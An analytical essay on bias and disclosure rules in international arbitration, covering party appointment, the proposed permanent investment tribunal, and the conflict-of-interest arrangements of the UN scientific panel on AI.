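In principle, Halliburton faced the easier test because it had to show only a real possibility of bias, while Spain had to show an obvious appearance of bias. Halliburton lost and Spain won mainly because of the facts. Halliburton discovered the problem during its case, when Rokison could still explain himself and limit the overlap. By the time Spain found out, the tribunal had issued an award that relied on Brattle's figures, and the other arbitrators could no longer correct for the connection.

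### Repeat and overlapping appointments

Rokison's second appointment from Chubb also raises the question of financial dependence. Arbitrators are paid for each case, so one who relies on a single company or law firm for regular work has a reason not to disappoint it. Suppose six appointments from one firm provide half an arbitrator's income. She may decide each case honestly, but the other side will wonder whether she is hoping for a seventh.

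ICSID tribunals have disagreed about how much repeat appointments matter. In 2010, Tidewater, an oil services company, challenged Brigitte Stern because Venezuela had repeatedly appointed her. Her co-arbitrators rejected the challenge, treating multiple appointments in unrelated cases as neutral in themselves. The following year, in *OPIC Karimun v. Venezuela*, the arbitrators deciding a challenge to Philippe Sands took repeat appointments more seriously, because parties and their lawyers presumably choose the same person again when they think it improves their chances. They still rejected the challenge.

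Sands was also successfully challenged as an arbitrator on 11 February 2026. Aceris Law's *Buried Hill* (2026) describes the case, an ICSID dispute between the oil company Buried Hill and Turkmenistan over a field in the Caspian Sea. Turkmenistan appointed Sands to the tribunal while he was already hearing Buried Hill's contract claim against a Turkmen state enterprise over the same field. All three factual witnesses in the contract case were due to appear in both cases, and the contract hearing was expected to come first.

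Nobody had concealed anything, and Buried Hill had the same lawyers in both cases. Turkmenistan proposed to solve the problem by putting the record of the contract case before the ICSID tribunal. The other two arbitrators replied that the record would not give them the impressions Sands had formed while watching a witness under cross-examination, or what his colleagues in the contract case had told him in private. They removed him because a reasonable outsider would see an obvious risk of unconscious influence, and because he would know things that they could not test. They did not doubt that he could consciously keep the cases apart.

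The ruling gives more weight than the Supreme Court did in *Halliburton* to whether all members of a tribunal are deciding on roughly the same information. It also shows that disclosure alone is not always enough, since everyone in *Buried Hill* knew about the overlap but the other arbitrators could do nothing to remove it.

### What arbitrators must disclose now

Three sets of rules now spell out the duty in more detail. The best known, the International Bar Association's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (revised in 2024), sort common situations into coloured lists.

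| List | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red, non-waivable | The arbitrator cannot sit, even if the parties agree | The arbitrator is an employee of a party |
| Red, waivable | The arbitrator can sit only if all parties know the facts and expressly agree | The arbitrator has advised a party on the dispute |
| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose, and a party normally has 30 days to object | A party has appointed the arbitrator in two or more other cases within three years |
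| Green | The arbitrator need not disclose | The arbitrator has published a general article on a legal question that arises in the case |

In *Eiser*, the companies argued that the 2014 edition did not list a relationship between counsel and an expert. The committee answered that the lists were not exhaustive. The 2024 edition added to its orange list an arbitrator who, as counsel in another matter, is instructing an expert who appears in the current case. Its green list covers an arbitrator who has only heard the same expert testify in another arbitration. Under the 2024 edition, Alexandrov would have had to disclose the cases in which he was counsel and was instructing Lapuerta, but not those in which he had only sat as arbitrator and heard him testify.

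The Guidelines also expect parties to make reasonable enquiries, and presume that they know whatever those enquiries would have revealed. A state in Spain's position might now find it harder to explain why it had not searched published awards. This leaves some of the work of finding ties to the party with less information, since Spain had to look for cases that Alexandrov already knew about.

The Guidelines are binding only if the parties adopt them. Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* notes that the Supreme Court thought they could still help judges to identify conflicts. The English duty of disclosure is slightly different because it is judged from an objective observer's point of view, whereas under the Guidelines arbitrators disclose what might raise doubts in the eyes of the parties.

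Parliament put the English duty of disclosure into statute with the Arbitration Act 2025, which Jus Mundi's *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) counts among that year's main reforms. The Act applies to arbitrations that began after it took effect in August 2025. A person must disclose relevant circumstances as soon as reasonably practicable, starting when someone first approaches them about an appointment. The duty covers what they ought reasonably to know as well as what they do know, so an arbitrator cannot avoid it by failing to check. The Supreme Court had left open whether arbitrators must check. The Act does not add a separate duty of independence, because in a small profession many capable arbitrators have some connection to the parties or their lawyers.

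In 2023, the UN's trade law commission adopted a code of conduct for investor–state cases that addresses double-hatting, in which someone acts as arbitrator in one case and as counsel or expert witness in another. The main danger is that a lawyer who argues as counsel that a treaty clause protects investors may find it difficult to rule against that reading as arbitrator. She could also issue a ruling that supports her client's position and then cite it as a precedent in the client's case.

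Article 4 of the code bars an arbitrator from acting at the same time as counsel or expert in another case that involves any of the following:

- the same government measures
- the same or related parties
- the same provisions of the treaty or other document in which the state consented to arbitration

After the case ends, the restriction continues for three years in other cases that involve the same measures or parties, and for one year in those that involve only the same provisions. The parties can agree to waive the whole restriction. The code applies only if a treaty, a set of rules or the parties adopt it.

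A complete ban on arbitrators also working as counsel would have been simpler, but it would have favoured established arbitrators, who can afford to give up that work. Younger lawyers can rarely live on one or two appointments. Investment arbitration already relies heavily on a small group of established arbitrators.

The compromise would not have stopped Alexandrov from working with Brattle, because his cases for Peru did not involve Spain, the solar companies or the treaty on which they relied. An arbitrator can work as counsel in unrelated cases and still depend on the same expert in both roles. Only the code's separate disclosure rules would have applied to Alexandrov, because they cover professional relationships with expert witnesses over the previous five years.

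### Do these duties invite tactical challenges?

Many arbitrators worry that wide disclosure gives a party material to use against them. At ICSID, a challenge normally suspends the case until the challenge is decided, which helps a government or company that wants to delay paying. A party can also use a challenge to try to remove an arbitrator it fears. Even a weak challenge may achieve this, because the arbitrator may resign to avoid prolonging the dispute, as Alexandrov did in *SolEs Badajoz*. An arbitrator who answers a challenge angrily can also create a new problem, as happened in *Burlington*.

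Some records fit this worry. ConocoPhillips's claim against Venezuela produced eight decisions on challenges between 2012 and 2022, and a claim against it by two Owens-Illinois companies produced four. All twelve failed. At the London Court of International Arbitration, only two of 39 challenges between 2017 and 2022 succeeded, and respondents brought most of the 39, according to the CIS Arbitration Forum (2026). They usually gain more from delay than claimants do. Respondents also increasingly challenged whole tribunals, which looks more like an attempt to restart a case than a complaint about one person's ties.

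But a low success rate can mean that most challenges are frivolous or that the test is too strict, and these figures don't show which. Challenges are also uncommon. The CIS Arbitration Forum counts 32 challenges against 1,864 new cases under the London institution's own rules, or 1.7%. If disclosure regularly led to tactical challenges, we would expect more of them, though arbitrators in those years may have disclosed too little for parties to use.

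Disclosure also prevents some tactical challenges, which weakens the objection. Once an arbitrator reveals a tie, the other side must object promptly or lose the right to do so. If the tie stays hidden, the losing side has a strong incentive to search for it after the award. Had Alexandrov told the parties about Lapuerta in 2014, Spain would probably have had to object within weeks. At worst, the companies would have needed a new arbitrator before the hearing. Instead, they lost a €128 million award after six years of litigation.

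Disclosure can still become so broad that it is useless. An arbitrator who lists two hundred conferences, former students and distant colleagues may hide the one relationship that matters, perhaps on purpose. A green list of harmless contacts helps if arbitrators use it. Deciding challenges quickly and making unsuccessful challengers pay the costs would discourage delay without withholding information from the parties. The Arbitration Act 2025 also protects arbitrators in England from paying the costs of a removal case unless they acted in bad faith, so a party is less able to frighten them into resigning.

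It is harder to decide what to do when an arbitrator fails to disclose a tie that would not justify removal. Under the Guidelines and the UN code, non-disclosure does not by itself establish bias, and Rokison kept his seat after breaching his duty to disclose. That is fair to the other side, which should not lose months of work over an arbitrator's harmless omission. But if arbitrators face no penalty for failing to disclose a minor tie, busy ones have little reason to look for it. A tribunal or court could reduce the arbitrator's fee for the breach and leave the award in place.

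## Jan Paulsson's proposal to end appointment by the parties

Besides any ties that must be disclosed, every party-appointed arbitrator has an obvious one to the side that appointed them. Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator and law professor, argued in a lecture at the University of Miami on 29 April 2010 that this tie is the problem and that parties should stop choosing arbitrators on their own. Researchers have since counted arbitrators' dissents and run an experiment on whether arbitrators favour the side that appointed them. States are negotiating a permanent investment tribunal in which neither side of a dispute would choose its own judge.

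### The argument of 2010

Paulsson called his lecture *Moral Hazard in International Dispute Resolution*, after the insurance term for the temptation to be careless when someone else bears the loss. Mourre (2010), in *Are unilateral appointments defensible?*, summarizes Paulsson's argument that parties have no right to appoint arbitrators, and that the practice conflicts with impartial dispute resolution because nobody can expect a party to accept an award made by its opponent's arbitrator.

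*Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (2009), a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post from a year earlier, gives more of the reasoning. If the parties choose every arbitrator together, or a neutral institution chooses them all, both sides have equal reason to trust each arbitrator. But a party that chooses alone usually cares only about winning, so the contest between the parties continues in the tribunal's deliberations.

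This argument holds even if everyone is honest. An arbitrator, like many judges ad hoc, may vote for her appointer out of conviction, but the other side still faces someone its opponent chose for her likely vote.

Paulsson proposed that a neutral body select any arbitrator whom the parties do not choose jointly (quoted in Swiss Arbitration Association, 2021). As a compromise, he would accept appointments from an existing list of qualified people, provided the list is composed judiciously. In *The pernicious institution of the party-appointed arbitrator*, Smit (2010) wanted states to amend their investment treaties so that a neutral institution appointed every arbitrator in investment disputes.

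### Dissents by the losing side's appointee

The most quoted statistic in the debate comes from a 2009 study of investment cases by Albert Jan van den Berg, another well-known arbitrator. He found that whenever a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion, the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. He defended the finding in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015).

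If appointment made no difference, the winning side's appointees would write about half of these opinions. The probability that the losing side's appointees wrote even ten in a row would then be 1 in 1,024. So chance cannot explain the pattern, although it might result from selection rather than loyalty.

Later studies also find that dissents strongly tend to come from the losing party's appointee, but not always. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, in *A question of impartiality*, examined 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators. The losing party's appointees dissented roughly three times as often as the other arbitrators, which is about 75% of the dissents if the comparison is with the rest of the tribunal combined, or 60% if it is with each of the other members individually. The number of dissents did not correlate significantly with the arbitrators' nationality or gender, or with whether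 an investor or a state had appointed them.

In *Dissenting for career advancement*, the political scientists Peinhardt and Miller (2026) examined each arbitrator's first dissent in investment cases completed by 2022. In these dissents, investors' appointees favoured the investor 70% of the time, and states' appointees favoured the state 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that their figures may differ from van den Berg's because of the cases they included or how they coded opinions. A dissent can be hard to classify, for instance when an arbitrator agrees that a state broke a treaty but would have awarded half the damages.

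These percentages describe only the cases in which someone dissented. Peinhardt and Miller found a dissent in 14% of cases. In the other 86%, if a party lost, its own appointee joined the decision against it. Judges ad hoc at the International Court of Justice, by contrast, side with the state that appointed them about 90% of the time. Party-appointed arbitrators therefore seem much more willing to rule against their appointers than the 100% figure suggests.

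But unanimity can also conceal bargaining. An appointee may sign an award against the side that appointed them in return for a smaller sum, as happened at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Outsiders cannot tell how often appointees do this.

### Do dissenters get more appointments?

An arbitrator who hopes for more work might dissent to show future clients where she stands. Peinhardt and Miller tested this idea by following 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appearances in six roles. After an arbitrator's first dissent, the probability of each role changed as follows:

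| Later role | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by a state | +28 |
| Arbitrator appointed by an investor | +11 |
| Presiding arbitrator | −17 |
| Lawyer for an investor | −10 |
| Lawyer for a state | −8 |
| Expert | −4 |

A dissent that favoured the investor raised the probability that an investor would later appoint the dissenter by 19 percentage points, and one that favoured the state raised the probability of a later appointment by a state by 27 points. This fits the theory that parties reward arbitrators who show sympathy for their side, while the people who choose presiding arbitrators avoid such arbitrators.

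But the study does not show that dissenters get more work. It measures the share of each person's appearances in each of six roles, so the changes add up to zero, and someone who stopped appearing altogether after a dissent would not count as a failure. Many lawyers also work as counsel before they become arbitrators, and only arbitrators can dissent, so part of the shift from counsel to arbitrator may be ordinary career progress. The fall in presiding roles is harder to explain this way, since one would expect those to go to experienced arbitrators.

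Peinhardt and Miller accept that their results are correlations. They also cite a contrary 2021 study by Weijia Rao, which found that arbitrators tend to vote against their earlier reputations, perhaps to look neutral. Most arbitrators never dissent. The most frequent dissenter in Peinhardt and Miller's data, with ten dissents, is Charles Brower, one of the main defenders of party appointment.

### The experiment with concealed appointers

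Researchers cannot easily tell from case records whether an arbitrator favours the party that appointed her because it chose someone who already agreed with it (selection) or because being chosen led her to favour it (an affiliation effect).

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated them with a survey experiment on arbitration professionals around the world. They told some international arbitrators, chosen at random, that a party had appointed them, and gave others a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator does not know who made the choice (Sergio Puig, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016). Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. Yet the arbitrators who were told that a party had appointed them tended to favour that party, so selection cannot be the whole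 explanation.

This survey provides the best evidence for Paulsson's view because it isolates the effect of being chosen. But a real arbitrator, unlike a survey respondent, spends months on the evidence and has to defend a position to two colleagues, who might correct a slight lean. Real appointees also receive fees and may hope for another appointment, which could strengthen the lean.

Puig proposes blind appointment as a remedy, in which each party would still choose an arbitrator, but through an intermediary that didn't tell the arbitrator which party had chosen her. CPR, an American dispute resolution organization, offers a version of this in its rules. Davis, a lawyer at Aceris, called it a useful compromise but knew of no reported case in which parties had used it. He expected problems with interviews, disclosure and challenges. For example, a party can't interview a candidate without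 revealing its interest, and an arbitrator who faces a challenge can guess that the challenger didn't choose her.

Arbitrators may also guess which side appointed them by looking at their own careers. Someone who received nine of her last ten appointments from investors will assume that an investor chose her again, and will usually be right. Blinding should work best for arbitrators who receive appointments from both sides, whose impartiality may worry people least. Each party can also still look for someone who shares its views. The summary of Puig's research in International Law Reporter (2016) calls blinding promising against affiliation effects but acknowledges important limits.

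### The defence of party choice

Brower and Charles Rosenberg replied to Paulsson and van den Berg in 2013. In a speech based on their article, *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* (Brower), Brower argued that abolishing party appointments and dissents would hold back the development of arbitration. He sees the parties' choice of arbitrators as a source of legitimacy that makes them more willing to accept an award.

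This argument has some historical support. Iran and the United States would hardly have agreed in 1981 to a tribunal made up only of outsiders. But this shows only that two hostile governments wanted their own members, not that private companies would refuse to arbitrate without them. Croatia had its own appointee and still rejected the award on its border with Slovenia.

The popularity of party appointment is weaker evidence for keeping it than it appears. Seven years after Paulsson's lecture, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments* reported that users had answered him with a "resounding no". But each side wants to keep its own choice as long as the other side has one, and both might prefer a tribunal in which neither had a choice.

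Defenders also say that parties know what expertise a case needs. A company in a dispute over a dam may want someone who understands construction contracts, and a neutral institution might appoint a generalist. But parties tend to choose from a small group. Puig found that 93% of investment arbitrators were men, and that two women, Brigitte Stern and Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, held three-quarters of the appointments given to women. A good list could include more kinds of expertise than the parties now use.

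The argument that party-appointed arbitrators check the chair is stronger. If the chair misreads a contract or ignores an argument, the appointee of the side that stands to lose will point it out, and a threatened dissent forces the majority to give better reasons. *A Defense of Dissents* raises the possibility that dissents reflect the growing maturity of investment arbitration rather than a defect in appointments. But two neutral colleagues could also correct the chair, and they would have no reason to defend a bad argument.

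Finally, defenders attribute van den Berg's figure to selection. Parties appoint people with known views, so when a party loses, its appointee is the member most likely to disagree sincerely. That is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but Paulsson objects to a party's power to choose someone for those views. The experiment also suggests that appointees' prior views are only part of the cause.

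### The cost of partisan arbitrators

A simple model suggests that appointing a partisan does not backfire, although some practitioners say it does because the chair soon notices and stops listening. In the model, each impartial arbitrator has a 70% chance of reaching the right result, independently of the others, and a partisan always votes for the side that appointed them.

| Tribunal | Chance that the first side wins when it should win | Chance that the first side wins when it should lose |
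|---|---|---|
| Three impartial arbitrators | 78% | 22% |
| An impartial chair and two opposed partisans | 70% | 30% |
| Two impartial arbitrators and one partisan for the first side | 91% | 51% |

Two opposed partisans cancel each other out here too, but the chair then decides alone, so the tribunal makes more mistakes than it would with three independent opinions. If only the first side appoints a partisan, it wins about half of the cases it should lose, because it needs only one of the other two arbitrators to make a mistake in its favour.

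A party that expects its opponent to appoint a partisan therefore has a strong reason to do the same. Three impartial arbitrators would serve both parties better, but neither party can achieve this alone. Paulsson's rule would solve the problem by binding both sides at once. The model exaggerates the danger, since real appointees are rarely complete partisans. A chair can also discount a predictable colleague's arguments, although that colleague's vote still counts.

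### Rosters in European Union treaties

Some governments have started to drop party appointment from their treaties. The Netherlands did so in a draft model investment treaty in May 2018, and Global Arbitration News traced the debate behind it to Paulsson's lecture.

The European Union has gone further in CETA, its trade agreement with Canada, which provides for a standing roster of fifteen members appointed by a joint committee of the two sides. Five are EU nationals, five are Canadians and five are from other countries. One member from each group hears each case, and the third-country member chairs. The tribunal's president assigns members by a rotation that is supposed to be random and unpredictable. Members may not work as counsel in other investment disputes, and the President of the International Court of Justice decides challenges to them. The EU's agreements with Singapore and Vietnam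 follow the same pattern with smaller rosters.

A Canadian company's claim against an EU member under CETA would therefore be heard by one Canadian, one European and a neutral chair, much like claims in the chambers of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Neither side could choose a member for her views on the case. But members would serve five-year terms that the joint committee could renew once, so they would have some reason to care what governments think of their rulings. When the EU and Canada began to apply most of CETA provisionally in 2017, they left out the rules creating this tribunal.

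### The UNCITRAL draft

The EU also wants a permanent investment court for many countries, with a separate body to hear appeals, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Time, Form and Coalitions* describes. States have been discussing reform since 2017 in a working group of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) would choose the members and assign cases as follows:

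1. Each member state may nominate up to two candidates. The member states, meeting as a conference, can also hold an open call.
2. A screening committee of seven checks the candidates' qualifications and publishes a list of those it finds suitable.
3. States elect members from the list by secret ballot, with seats for each region. A winner needs two-thirds of the states voting, and these must include a majority of all member states.
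4. Members receive a salary and serve one nine-year term, with no reappointment.
5. The tribunal's president and vice-president form panels of three and assign each case to a panel at random. They replace any member who shares a nationality with either side, or move the case to another panel.

The last step removes national members, as de Lapradelle wanted in 1920, instead of balancing them as the International Court of Justice does. The single term also deals with the worry that judges seeking re-election will try to please governments. The numbers of candidates, committee members, years and panel members are in square brackets because states have not settled them.

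They have not agreed to create the tribunal either. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026), on a session held that March, records that delegations took part without committing to join or even support the tribunal. They had not decided whether its jurisdiction should be exclusive, or how many states must ratify the statute before it takes effect.

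In July 2026 the full Commission adopted eleven procedural provisions for investment cases and the final draft of a statute for a centre to advise poorer states, which still needs the UN General Assembly's approval, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). The standing tribunals are the main task for the coming year. On 25 August Singapore announced a bid to host the first-level tribunal (Singapore's Ministry of Law, *Singapore to Put Forward Bid to Host Multilateral Investment Tribunal*). Delegates met again in Ninh Binh, Vietnam, from 7 to 9 September, according to IOMed (2026), a mediation organization that attended as an observer. The working group planned to return to the draft statutes in January 2027 and hoped to finish its texts in March.

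### How bias could return when states choose everyone

Only governments would vote for the tribunal's members, although every ordinary case would have a government on one side and an investor on the other. A government that expects to be sued often will prefer candidates who read investors' rights narrowly. Governments also want protection for their own companies abroad, so they won't all prefer the same kind of candidate. But investors would lose their choice of arbitrator, while the states they sue would still help choose every member. The open call could reduce this imbalance if business groups and civil society organizations could nominate candidates, but the conference of states would decide who may nominate.

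The number of ratifications needed for the statute to take effect matters because the states that have joined by then will elect the tribunal's first members. In March, some delegations wanted 10 to 30 ratifications, and others wanted 60, 75 or more. If 30 states had joined, including all 27 EU members, the EU states could elect the entire bench by voting together. With 75 members, they could no longer elect anyone alone, but they could still block any candidate, because the other 48 states would fall short of the 50 votes needed if everyone voted. A secret ballot makes it harder to enforce voting as a bloc.

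States would also keep influence after the election. The conference sets the members' pay and approves the budget. Under the draft, any joint interpretation of a treaty by its parties binds the panel. The draft sets no time limit for these interpretations, so two governments could in principle agree on one that defeats a claim already under way. It also allows voluntary contributions from states, organizations and private donors. Several delegations worried about conflicts of interest, and one suggestion was to accept contributions only from member states. Companies then couldn't fund the tribunal, but governments that appear before it still could.

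The tribunal would also decide challenges to its own members. Its president and vice-president would determine whether there are justifiable doubts about a colleague, whereas CETA and the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal leave that decision to an outside authority.

A gap in the nationality rule would be easier to fix. The draft may let a state nominate a foreigner, but the rule for assigning cases excludes only members who share a nationality with one of the parties. If Peru nominated a Spanish professor and she was elected, she could hear a case against Peru. Peru would not have chosen her for that dispute, but she would owe Peru her place on the tribunal, and the experiment suggests that being chosen can be enough to make someone favor the side that chose them. A party could challenge her, but the draft doesn't list nomination by a party among its examples of grounds for disqualification.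 A rule that no member may hear a case involving the state that nominated them would close the gap.

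## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

No international body yet rules on how dangerous a particular AI system or developer is. The closest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, forty experts who review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI for the United Nations. States vote in its members, as they do the judges of the International Court of Justice. Many members also earn their living in the field they assess, as arbitrators do. Courts and arbitral tribunals have procedures for recusal and challenge, but the panel's founding resolution provides for neither. It relies on members' disclosures, which it doesn't require anyone to publish.

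### From open call to appointment

The panel's rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN then chose the members in four steps:

1. Anyone qualified could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Governments could nominate people too, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration".
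2. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: its telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.
3. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended forty people on 4 February 2026.
4. The General Assembly appointed all forty on 12 February for a three-year term.

The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. At their first meeting in March, the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

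States had less choice over the panel's members than they have in elections to the International Court of Justice, where candidates compete for seats. The Assembly received forty names for forty places, so the real selection happened inside the UN. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres identified the three bodies that reviewed the candidates. Those bodies now also supply the panel's secretariat, which does not direct the scientific work. But the resolution doesn't rule out a second term, and if the UN uses the same process in 2029, members who want to stay will need the approval of offices they have worked with for three years.

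### Two per nationality, two per employer

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators added the nationality limit and the ban on UN staff at a late stage, and made disclosure of conflicts of interest mandatory. IISD's list of the nominees shows that China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one.

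The limits work less well for companies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members work mainly for big American technology firms. The UN's *Panel Members* page identifies them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. The nationality limit counts them as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, regardless of their American employers. The affiliation limit doesn't restrict them either, because each works for a different company. In principle, twenty companies could fill the whole panel with two employees each.

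At least eleven panel members hold posts at American universities or companies, although only two are Americans. Most of these ties are probably harmless, since a Latvian professor at Princeton does not work for the US government. But a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a member's employer may matter more than her nationality.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a good reason to include some people from industry. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that only a handful of actors had trained the most advanced models. Without anyone from those companies, the panel would know little beyond what the companies chose to publish.

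### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It objected to the UN's role in AI and did not single out any member. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

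Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Saying he managed the bank overstates his job, but he is a senior employee of a company his government controls.

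The UN addresses such worries by having members serve in their personal capacity, so they do not represent a government or an employer. Members are meant to give their own views, but this rule does not change who pays them or who could dismiss them. The Iranian members of the claims tribunal in The Hague also had a formal duty to be impartial.

A ban on government ties would be hard to apply evenly. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. Neznamov's position may be more worrying than theirs, because Sberbank is both a business and an arm of the state. But someone would have to draw that distinction case by case, and the resolution does not give anyone that task. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could reject Neznamov only by rejecting the other thirty-nine.

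### Disclosure without a public recusal rule

As part of their nomination, candidates must disclose "all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. The first disclosure therefore goes to the UN offices that handle the applications. Members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not specify who receives the updates. It also did not require Guterres to show the disclosures to the states that voted on his list. Ukraine based its complaint about Neznamov on "available information".

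The wording leaves candidates to decide which interests might affect their impartiality. The arbitrator Stanimir Alexandrov evidently did not think he needed to disclose his work with the expert whose evidence he was judging. A form that asked for every employer, grant and shareholding would depend less on the candidate's judgement.

The resolution contains no procedure for recusal or removal. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of member states adopts the conflict-of-interest rules. The AI panel avoids that political control, but its leaders must write rules that bind themselves and their colleagues.

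In June 2026 the European Union asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. According to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. She said members also raised any concerns about undue influence with one another. Most of these measures keep outsiders away from the panel's discussions but do little about a member whose employer has a stake in the result.

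Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies "including recusal" where necessary. If so, some members may have privately promised to stay out of certain topics, but readers of the panel's reports can't tell which members or which topics.

It is also unclear what would happen if a conflict arose after a member's appointment. If a professor on the panel took a job at an AI company in 2027, she would have to disclose it, but nothing in the resolution would make her step aside or leave. The affiliation limit applies to "selected candidates", so it may not cover members who change jobs after they are appointed. The General Assembly could presumably end a member's term with a new resolution. It could also add rules for such conflicts when it reviews the panel's terms of reference, which it may do in its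 2027–28 session.

### The criticism of July 2026

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the members had asked readers to trust their independence without showing how they protected it. They pointed out that the report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from help in kind, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

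The size of a donation matters because a donor who pays for one meeting has less influence than a donor who pays for most of the budget. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions and calls for them to be public, but a list of donors without amounts arguably satisfies that. In June Bengio told the Assembly that a meeting in Madrid had been vital to the report, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings. Spain, one of the donors, had offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. None of this is improper, but a co-chair who has to ask governments for money may hesitate to annoy them. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooled funding, so that no single government's donation pays for a particular output.

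They were less convincing about political interference. They found it unclear whether states could filter the AI panel's work as they can the IPCC's, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But the UN's FAQ had already ruled out UN review or approval of the findings, and in the report itself the members claimed full discretion over its content.

Another complaint was that the report smoothed over disagreement. The members described it as a "broad consensus" that no one had to endorse in every detail. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that each member could refuse to sign off at the end of the drafting, and the report would record the refusal, but no one could veto the majority's view. Nobody refused. This procedure keeps one member from blocking the report, but rejecting a whole report is a drastic way to object to one paragraph. Readers still don't know how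 many members doubted a particular finding.

Because the panel seeks consensus, its four industry members, out of forty, might get a sentence softened by holding out for milder language, though they cannot force a conclusion on the others. Ressa said that the need for agreement pushed the panel towards the centre, and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members chose their own working groups according to their expertise, so a company's researcher could end up drafting the passages closest to the company's business.

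Tucker and colleagues also worried about the opposite influence. They thought the report gave too much space to advanced models and catastrophic risks, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and too little to the harms of existing systems. They noted that the members criticized developers for testing their own products but relied heavily on evidence from developers. An employee's conflict of interest would not explain both complaints. A published method for choosing topics and weighing evidence would help with both.

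The article disclosed the critics' own ties. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network.

The panel does not appear to have answered the article directly or adopted its main proposal, a standing committee on conflicts with rules for recusal. The issue returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. But a shared donor is usually a weaker tie than a salary, and the UN's website already showed that some members worked for AI companies.

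### How other scientific bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with three older institutions. The EU has also set up a scientific panel to help enforce its AI Act, and that panel has stricter rules than the UN's.

| Body | How experts declare their interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Individual forms in a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests before meetings and reports |
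| IPCC | Confidential individual forms, which a standing committee reviews |
| EU scientific panel on AI | A public declaration from each expert, with procedures run by the EU's AI Office |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Disclosure at nomination and afterwards, with no duty to publish |

When disclosure forms are public, a journalist or former colleague may notice a consultancy that a member forgot to list. Members may disclose more sensitive facts on confidential forms, such as a spouse's shares or unannounced work for a company, but the public then has to trust the people who read the forms. The IPCC has a known committee that reviews them, whereas outsiders can't read the UN AI panel's forms or tell who checks them.

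Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's approach, which suits the panel better than confidential review would. Publication might well put off some good candidates, which is the usual objection to it, but with about 65 applicants for every seat, the UN could do without a few.

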